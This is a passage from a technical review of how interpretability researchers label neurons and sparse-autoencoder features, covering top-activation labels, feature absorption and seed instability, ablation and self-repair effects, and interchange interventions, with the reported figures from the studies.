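| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

MILAN bases its labels on a channel's top 15 images and CLIP-Dissect on the top 100. A channel has about nine times as much effect on one of its top 15 images as on an average image, so these methods use images where the channel matters most. But there are so few of these images that nearly all of the channel's effect is on other images.

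Top Impact adds up effects over the whole collection, so thousands of tiny effects can outweigh a few large ones. A label based on the top images may therefore be adequate to explain decisions about similar images. It is less trustworthy when the unit is only moderately active, as units often are on ordinary inputs.

Some weak activations may have no describable meaning. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a channel's activations into five ranges and searches for a formula to describe each. In layers that replace negative values with zero, the lowest range matched no specific concept 93 percent of the time. Higher ranges can match quite different things. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a neuron that recognizes windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges.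 It also reports that lower activations tend to pick out backgrounds and the highest ones small foreground objects.

### A dog photograph explained as "snow"

Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 (Oikarinen and Weng call the channels neurons) responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A method that uses only the images that activate it most will label it "snow" or something similar.

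Suppose the network classifies a photograph of a dog on a living-room carpet, and neuron 136, labeled "snow", is moderately active. An explanation built from the labels would list "snow" as a reason for the answer, though the photograph contains no snow. A reader might conclude that the network recognizes dogs partly by snowy backgrounds, which is plausible because image networks sometimes rely on backgrounds. The reader might then collect more pictures of dogs indoors to correct a fault the network doesn't have.

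Ablation wouldn't reveal the mistake because it doesn't test the label. If setting neuron 136 to zero lowered the score for "dog", a reader who believed the label could easily take this as confirmation that the network had used snow.

Oikarinen and Weng's own labels are weighted lists of concepts. For an image $x$, the list predicts the activation

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the image shows concept $c_i$. They choose up to ten concepts and weights that best fit the neuron's activations over the whole training portion of the images, weak activations included. For neuron 136 the list begins with 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled". Suppose it also has a weight of 0.8 for "dog" (an invented figure). For the dog on the carpet, the predicted activation is 0.8, all of it from "dog". For a skier with no dog it is 2.60,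 all from "ski". The same neuron can then appear as "dog" in one explanation and "ski" in the other.

A neuron's weaker and stronger activations can have related meanings. Neuron 140 in the same block responds to birds at all activation strengths, though the kind of bird varies with the strength, so "bird" would be a reasonable label for most decisions.

Oikarinen and Weng also tested whether their lists capture what the rest of the network uses. They replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the loss changed on each image:

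$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{pred}}(x) - L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{mean}}(x) - L(x)|}$$

Here $L$ is the network's normal loss, $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the loss with the predicted activation in place, and $L_{\text{mean}}$ is the loss with the neuron fixed at its average. This ablation score is 1 if the activation predicted from the label can replace the real one without changing the loss, and 0 if it does no better than the average.

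The best version of the weighted lists scored an average of 0.073 across the neurons in the last block of ResNet-50, compared with 0.022 for labels from CLIP-Dissect, 0.017 for those from Network Dissection and 0.014 for those from MILAN. So even with the richest labels, replacing a neuron with its description disturbed the output about 93 percent as much as removing all variation in the neuron's activation.

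The two results agree, even though the weighted lists look better by correlation, which averaged 0.38 when another model judged which concepts each image showed. A label can have a respectable correlation and still miss most of what the neuron passes on. A prediction with correlation $r$ leaves errors that are typically $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as large as always predicting the average would. For $r = 0.38$ this is about 0.93, so if the loss changes in proportion to the error, the disturbance should shrink by only about 7 percent.

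### One neuron in four collections of text

A neuron's label also depends on which inputs the researcher used. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels had characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection alone would have suggested a clear label that was wrong for the other two.

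They repeated this with 25 neurons, using four collections totaling about 625,000 sentences. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-activating sets, but in only 14 percent of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The annotators also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets for random directions in activation space. So a clear theme in a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron stands for a concept. Bau and colleagues had found that the original channels of an image network matched far more concepts than random mixtures did, but they used a stricter test and a different kind of network.

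Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the shape of BERT's activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and share a theme, even if the direction has no such meaning elsewhere. Human readers also contribute to the illusion because they see patterns too readily.

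Some neurons did have consistent associations with words. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs. This happened in all four collections for 1.9 percent of pairs, far more than chance would produce. But most associations held in only some of the collections. If someone labels BERT's neurons using Quora questions and then uses those labels to explain a decision about a news report, the explanation may reflect patterns in the Quora questions more than what drove the decision.

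### Splitting and absorption in SAE features

Researchers turned to SAE features largely to avoid polysemantic neurons, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. But how an SAE divides up concepts depends on the size of its dictionary and how strongly training pushes it to keep few features active.

In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with separate features for words that start with a lowercase "l" and words that start with an uppercase "L". They consider this mostly harmless, because both features are easy to identify and their labels are accurate.

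A more serious problem appeared in the same family of SAEs, which Google DeepMind had trained on its language model Gemma 2 2B. Researchers gave the model words and asked for the first letter. In one SAE, feature 6510 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on the word "short", although the model could spell it. Feature 1085 fired instead, which responds to variants of "short" and would be labeled simply "short".

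Feature 1085 also encoded "starts with S". Its direction overlapped only a little with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as feature 6510's did. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the model's activations. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than ablating any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from its direction before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect.

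In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a more general one. An explanation of why the model answered "S" for "short" would list the "short" feature and leave out "starts with S". A reader might reasonably conclude that the model had memorized the first letter of "short", when it was using much the same direction as for other words that start with S.

The SAE's training favors this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" always involves both. Two separate features, each with a value of 1, reconstruct the model's activations perfectly, with a penalty proportional to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions also reconstructs them perfectly, but with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Its penalty is therefore lower, provided that the general "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short".

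Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple setting of this kind, and reproduced absorption in a toy model with four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific one.

One study measured absorption in real models by looking for words whose first letter a probe could read from the activations, but for which all of that letter's features were inactive. A case counted as absorption only if ablation showed that one other feature, pointing partly in the letter's direction, had by far the largest effect. Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including SAEs trained for the study on two other models, and was more common in SAEs that were larger or had fewer features active at once. The count is probably too low because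 it misses cases in which several features share the absorbed concept. Spelling is also an unusually tidy task, with many words under each letter, so the rate may be different for other concepts.

### Features that change with the random seed

Another problem is that an SAE's features depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with its closest available counterpart in another. Each feature has one direction that determines when it fires and another that determines what it adds. They counted a pair as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both directions (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular).

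Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, shared only 30 percent of their features. Two SAEs for a smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. When nine SAEs were trained for Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Features that appear in only one SAE had lower-scoring labels on average, but some scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a detection test. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.1 and responded to characters inside longer words. Two researchers using different SAEs could therefore explain how the same model processed the same sentence with different features, all with convincing labels.

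Both explanations may still be true, just as "partly north and partly east" and "northeast" can both accurately describe the same direction on a map. But we couldn't treat either one as a list of the model's own units of computation. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Later work is somewhat reassuring about the features that matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They used a looser definition of a match, based only on what a feature adds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

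The unstable features fired less often, usually on fragments of words, punctuation or other surface details. To compensate for the lower firing rate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the model's predictions much less. An explanation that ranks features by their effect on the output should therefore contain relatively few unstable ones. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each SAE. This suggests that different SAEs often represent information in the same region but divide it into different features. More training reduced the share of unstable features but left it at about 8 percent.

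Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Nearly all the stable features disappeared, but some labels still had high detection scores. A label can therefore predict when a feature fires even in a network that has learned nothing, because the network still responds differently to different words.

Even a feature that appears in every run may have a misleading label. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a way to tell features for abstract ideas from those that respond to a nearby word. They measure how strongly each token in the preceding text influences a feature's activation, turn these influences into shares $p_t$ that add up to 1, and compute the entropy

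$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

$H$ is 0 if all the influence comes from one token and 7 if it is spread evenly over 128 tokens. Features that depended on context had a higher $H$ than features that responded to particular tokens in 73 to 84 percent of pairwise comparisons.

Lin and colleagues applied this to features that other researchers had selected for defending against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Most of the effective features had low values and seemed to respond to positions in the text that jailbreaks wrap around a request, although one would expect them to represent harmful intent. This casts doubt on any explanation that the model refused because it detected the harm, though a low value doesn't prove that a feature has no abstract meaning.

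### Labels that list several concepts

A unit with several meanings can be given a label for each. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that collects 1,000 passages with high average activation for a unit, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model label each group. OpenAI had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic", but the method gave it separate labels for quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

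The researchers scored a label by how often the unit was more active on text written to fit the label than on ordinary text, so guessing would score 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five PRISM labels averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels. But taking the best of five gives PRISM an advantage. The best of five labels borrowed at random from other neurons scored 0.65, as did the average PRISM label. Comparing 0.85 with the 0.65 from random labels is fairer, and it still shows that PRISM's lists contain information about the neurons.

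For SAE features, the best labels scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 in a Gemma model. The researchers take this as evidence that neurons can be easier to label than SAE features. But PRISM selects passages by average activation over 512 tokens, which may suit neurons better than features that fire on only a few tokens.

Another option is to label combinations of units. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that a single SAE feature can cover several unrelated concepts, and proposes labeling the set of inputs that activate several features together. If one feature fires on bookcases and fire stations, and another on fire stations and garages, an input that activates both probably shows a fire station. The number of combinations makes this difficult, since a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, not counting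 larger groups.

Activation strength can also help separate a unit's meanings. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares two ways of removing a concept from a language model: masking an SAE feature completely, or masking it only when its activation falls in the range associated with that concept. Masking only that range reduced the target concept about as much and did less damage to other concepts and to the model's fluency. The features tested therefore still mixed related concepts, and one label for a whole feature would not have shown which concept was present in a given input.

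## What happens when labeled units are removed

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a labeled unit is to remove, or ablate, the unit and see what changes. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about what these experiments show, partly because they measured different kinds of damage and partly because the results of ablation can be misleading.

### Overall accuracy and single classes

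Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that strongly favor one class of image matter more than others. If $\mu_{max}$ is a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average on all the other classes, its class selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

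A unit equally active on every class scores 0, and a unit active on only one class scores 1. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet gave a similar result. They concluded that trying to understand networks through their highly selective units "may be misleading".

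This is not quite a test of labeled units, because a unit can match a concept perfectly without favoring one class. Suppose a tree detector has an average activation of 4 on each of the 183 kinds of scene that contain trees and 0 on each of the other 182. Then $\mu_{-max}$ is 2, and the detector's selectivity is only $(4-2)/(4+2)$, or about 0.33. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features like trees, and that their results may not apply to that kind of selectivity.

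Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected to using overall accuracy to measure a unit's importance. They studied AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Unit 115 in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Setting it to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

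With so many classes, some units will have a large worst loss by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions in the layer's activation space, and the worst losses were smaller. They also looked for the units whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five of these lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

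The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts the overall damage from removing it, but found that it predicts the worst damage to any one class fairly well. They also tested whether the concepts a unit detects can be used to predict which class its removal will harm most. They trained a predictor on three networks, using each unit's match with about 1,200 visual concepts, and tested it on two others. Its predictions were correct 38.7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.3 percent for a random guess among 365 classes. Knowing what a unit detects therefore helps a good deal in predicting which decisions depend on it, although the predictor was wrong more often than right.

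How much a class depends on single units also varies with training. Dropout switches off units at random during training so that a network learns not to rely on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the worst losses in class accuracy from removing a unit shrank considerably, and fewer units matched a concept.

### The ski resort experiment

The best evidence for labeled units comes from Bau and colleagues, whose ski resort explanation appeared at the start. Their scene classifier, VGG-16, has 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each of 365 scene classes, they set each unit to zero in turn, without retraining the network, and ranked the units by how much accuracy fell in telling that class from all others. The test was balanced, so guessing would score 50 percent. They ranked the units on training images and ran the final tests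 on new ones, so the results don't depend on units that ranked high by chance.

The four most important units for ski resorts had the labels snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing four units eliminated 55 percent of the network's above-chance accuracy at recognizing ski resorts, while keeping only 20 units preserved 88 percent of it. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent when those 20 were removed, but it fell to 2.1 percent when only those 20 were kept, as one would expect if other scenes depend on other units.

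Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern to the ski resort result when they repeated the experiment for every class. Removing the 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.6 percent. Units important to many classes also tended to match their labels better than units important to one class or none.

These results are strong evidence that recognizing each class depends mostly on a few units. They are weaker evidence for the labels, because the researchers chose the units by their effects and only then looked at the labels. Shuffling the labels among the 512 units would not change any accuracy in the table. The labels make sense for ski resorts, but a unit that helps recognize ski resorts will usually be active on pictures of them, so its best-matching concept will probably be something in those pictures.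 For example, a unit that responded to bright white areas might well be labeled "snow".

The test also measures accuracy across a whole class. The fall from 81.4 to 64.0 percent is an average, so the four units might be decisive for one photograph and irrelevant to another. The balanced test is also fairly easy, since most of the other scenes contain no snow. It doesn't show whether the 20 units could distinguish a ski resort from a snowy village, and an explanation of a particular photograph might have to account for that distinction.

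Bau and colleagues came closer to testing explanations of single decisions. They altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to notice, but the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or the new one. This is what we would expect if explanations built from these units were faithful. But the attacks changed activations throughout the network, so the result doesn't show that these units caused the new answers.

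In experiments with image generators, researchers labeled units before removing them, rather than afterwards. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns random numbers into realistic pictures of churches. They set the 20 units that best matched "tree" to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent, while buildings remained and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had been. The label correctly predicted the effect, but nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees. A similar generator for kitchens has a unit that matches windows, but the generator can also draw large windows while that unit is inactive.

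They also forced 20 door units to high activations at chosen places in the church pictures. Doors of a suitable size and style appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or in the sky. A door unit's effect therefore depends on the activations around it, so "door" is an incomplete description of that effect even when the label is correct.

### Networks trained to avoid selectivity

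Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation can't settle whether selective units matter, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. They controlled selectivity during training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

Training penalizes selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and rewards it when $\alpha$ is positive. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. In another network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2 percent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

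A network might avoid the penalty by storing the same class information along directions that don't align with any single unit. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of that combination also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In those layers, the networks may therefore have kept selective directions but rotated them out of alignment with individual units. The last convolutional layer is also where Bau and colleagues found their ski resort units.

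These experiments show that a network can classify images well without very selective units, but not that an ordinary network, trained without the penalty, makes its decisions without them. An explanation has to be true of the network that made the decision, even if a different network could have reached the same answer another way. The penalty also targeted selectivity for classes, which a unit that detects trees well may not have. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that Leavitt and Morcos didn't test networks larger than ResNet18 or datasets larger than Tiny ImageNet.

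### What zero and average activations do

Some of the trouble with ablation comes from the value that replaces the activation. Zero is an ordinary value for a unit that is usually inactive. But if a unit's activation is always between 8 and 10, later layers have never received a zero from it, and setting it to zero may damage the output for reasons unrelated to the unit's label.

Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did significantly more damage than setting them to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks, so they used zero in all their main experiments. One possible explanation is that many units in image networks are inactive on most inputs. If a unit detects snow, setting it to zero indicates that there is no snow, which is true of most photographs, while setting it to its average indicates a little snow in every photograph.

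Later comparisons are mixed. In reward models, which score the answers of other language models, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that setting neurons to their averages (mean ablation) gave more variable results than setting them to zero (zero ablation). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in several language models and found that the choice usually made little difference. When one attribution method chose the neurons, the score for how necessary a group was averaged 0.49 with either type of ablation. When another attribution method chose them, it averaged 0.45 with mean ablation and 0.50 with zero ablation. But for two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, the scores were 0.49 and 0.48 with zero ablation and only 0.36 and 0.39 with mean ablation. An explanation that depends on a modest ablation effect should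 therefore hold up under both types of ablation.

### Two snow units

Another difficulty is that units can duplicate each other. Suppose a network has two snow units, A and B, each with an activation of 1 on photographs with snow and 0 on others. A later unit adds them together but can't exceed 1, and the score for "ski resort" is three times the result:

$$\text{score} = 3 \times \min(1, A + B)$$

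Zero ablation on a snowy photograph gives these scores:

| Units removed | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

Removing either unit alone would not lower the score, so testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though the whole score depends on snow. An explanation that lists snow is still right about how the network reached its answer, because both units were active and fed into the score.

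The opposite error occurs if the later unit needs both. Let the score be $3 \times \max(0, A + B - 1)$, which is also 3 on a snowy photograph. Removing either unit reduces the score to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it. The two losses add up to 6, twice the original score.

Mean ablation can hide an effect even when both units are ablated together. If half of all photographs show snow, each unit's average activation is 0.5. In the first network, replacing both activations with 0.5 gives a sum of 1 and a "ski resort" score of 3 on every photograph. The change looks harmless on a photograph of a ski resort, but the network now gives beaches the same high score.

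Leavitt and Morcos attribute some of the conflicting results on selectivity to this kind of duplication. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes work by Amjad and colleagues that fits this view. They found no benefit from selectivity when they removed single units, but a mild benefit when they removed several together.

### When later layers compensate

In the example, the second snow unit was active all along. In language models, later layers can also change what they do in response to an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player played. They removed whole attention layers, which move information between tokens, by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts.

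The study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer is removed and the outputs of later layers can change as a result. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

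Ablating a layer can lower a word's score by less than the layer contributed, because later layers compensate. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the word than before. Some late layers of neurons, which normally push down the score of the most likely word, also pushed it down less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score, so ablating a layer that had contributed 1.0 would lower the score by only about 0.3. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which might have taught it to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues warn against taking a small ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant.

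In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied smaller components and more varied text. They removed single attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention layer, in models from several families. They defined self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct word's score and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

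Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Average self-repair therefore can't be used to correct the ablation effect on a particular sentence.

Part of the repair happens because a language model divides its activations by their overall size before computing its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains ends up larger. Suppose the right word scores 10, with 0.5 of that coming from the head, and removing the head enlarges the rest by 2 percent. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this rescaling makes up for 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

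The replacement value matters here too. Among the tokens where one head in a small model contributed most, the rescaling enlarged the remaining activations on 100 percent with zero ablation, 98.75 percent with mean ablation, and 90.66 percent with values copied from other text. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right word's score even though the head had been adding to that score. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the rescaling fixed during the test.

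A few neurons accounted for much of the remaining repair. Some neurons normally counteract a head's output and stop when the head is removed. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most for one particular head made up for at least 10 percent of the head's contribution in over 40 percent of the cases tested. Which neurons compensated varied between prompts, so they are hard to identify in advance.

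Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers counteract each other even without an ablation. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. A labeled feature in one layer's output may therefore be partly gone a layer later. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that this is one reason why labels of SAE features fit their activations poorly.

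Compensation is a greater problem for measuring how much a unit matters than for finding the units that matter most. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they will often stand out even if ablation shows only part of their effect. Borderline components are easier to misjudge, and so are components whose effect is fully replaced by later layers.

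### Removing labeled units from current language models

The closest recent counterpart to the ski resort experiment is in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. The team used attribution to find the most influential neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts. They grouped neurons that were repeatedly influential on the same prompts, then tested the groups on another 10 million prompts.

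One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose words that start with a vowel after "an". The researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group seemed to matter on them. They measured how much the model's predictions changed using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they differ. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. When the researchers instead kept the six, plus four neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

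Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, much as with the two snow units, so a test that removed neurons one at a time would have missed the group's effect.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups, and removing one often produces the error that its label would lead one to expect:

| What the group does | Neurons | End of the prompt | Top prediction | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
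| Promotes words starting with a vowel after "an" | 6 | "Diagnostic services play an" | essential | crucial |
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Multiplies | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |
| Chooses the ending of an ordinal number | 21 | "Last updated date: 22" | nd | th |

This is better evidence for labels than a fall in accuracy, because the kind of error matches the group's supposed function. The tests also apply to individual prompts. But the researchers chose the groups for their influence and worked out their functions afterwards, and the table shows selected examples. Keeping a group was also enough only to replace the other neurons in its own layers, while the attention heads and all other layers still worked normally. Even by this standard, the groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3 percent of new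 prompts. The figure fell to 3.3 percent when the researchers required at least twelve layers.

SAE features also pass ablation tests when researchers remove several at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected features associated with tasks that a model picks up from its prompt, and compared removing them with removing other features that were about equally active. Removing the task features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by 4.3 to 82.1 points. In one case, removing nine task features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine other features that were about equally active left it at 93.6 percent on average.

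Results for single features are less dramatic. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose features associated with a single token, whose labels are easy to check. They subtracted each feature from the model's activations wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for that token. The score fell significantly more than it did with control features in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one kind of sparse autoencoder.

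Many of the individual effects were tiny. The score changed by more than 0.1 for 58 percent of number features, but for only 13 percent of features for ordinary nouns. The model may still use the other noun features, because the test measured only whether a feature for "snow" makes the model more likely to predict "snow". Such a feature might instead help it predict "storm" or "man".

The effect of removing a feature also depended on the SAE. Cho and colleagues removed a feature, read a prediction directly from that layer, and checked whether the token kept roughly its old place in the ranking of likely words. In Gemma 3 1B, it did for 91 percent of features from one family of SAEs and 68 percent from another. The model was the same, so the difference must come from how the SAEs divide up its activations. Removing a feature with the same label will seem harmless if the SAE spreads information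 about the token over several features, and damaging if it concentrates that information in one.

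## Swapping a unit's activation between two inputs

Ablation can show that a unit matters, but not that its label is right. An interchange intervention tests the label better because the label implies a particular new answer. Suppose a language model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024", and a researcher thinks one neuron carries the year. The researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation, and then runs the 2023 sentence with the neuron set to that recorded activation. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer "2001". If it still answers "2024", it isn't relying on this neuron alone for the year. If it answers with an unrelated word, the neuron matters, but the result doesn't support the label.

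The new activation is also one that the neuron takes on a real sentence, so a swap keeps the neuron in its natural range.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model gives the answer that the label predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[M_{u \leftarrow u(s)}(b) = y(b,s)\right]$$

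Here $b$ is the input the model is processing, $s$ is the input that supplies the activation $u(s)$, and $y(b,s)$ is the predicted answer. The bracket equals 1 when its two sides are equal and 0 otherwise. Testing every pair is usually impractical, so researchers estimate the score from a random sample (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

Sometimes neither input would produce the predicted answer on its own. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give an example from addition in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. A model adding 17 and 25 has to carry a one, and a model adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If some unit represents whether to carry a one, then moving its activation from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. A model that was merely damaged by the swap would be unlikely to answer 32 consistently, so a high score on this test would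 be strong evidence for the label.

Whether a score is high depends on the pairs of inputs. A unit with no effect scores 0 percent if the swap should change the answer on every pair, but 50 percent if the answer should stay the same on half of them.

### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues used swaps and a test of activation to audit the labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. For the activation test, they drew 300 neurons at random from those whose labels scored well on OpenAI's measure (at least 0.8). They counted about 1,700 such neurons, though OpenAI reported just over 1,000 in its summary.

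For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one into a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those strings fit the label. When they checked the sentences by hand, more than 95 percent were valid.

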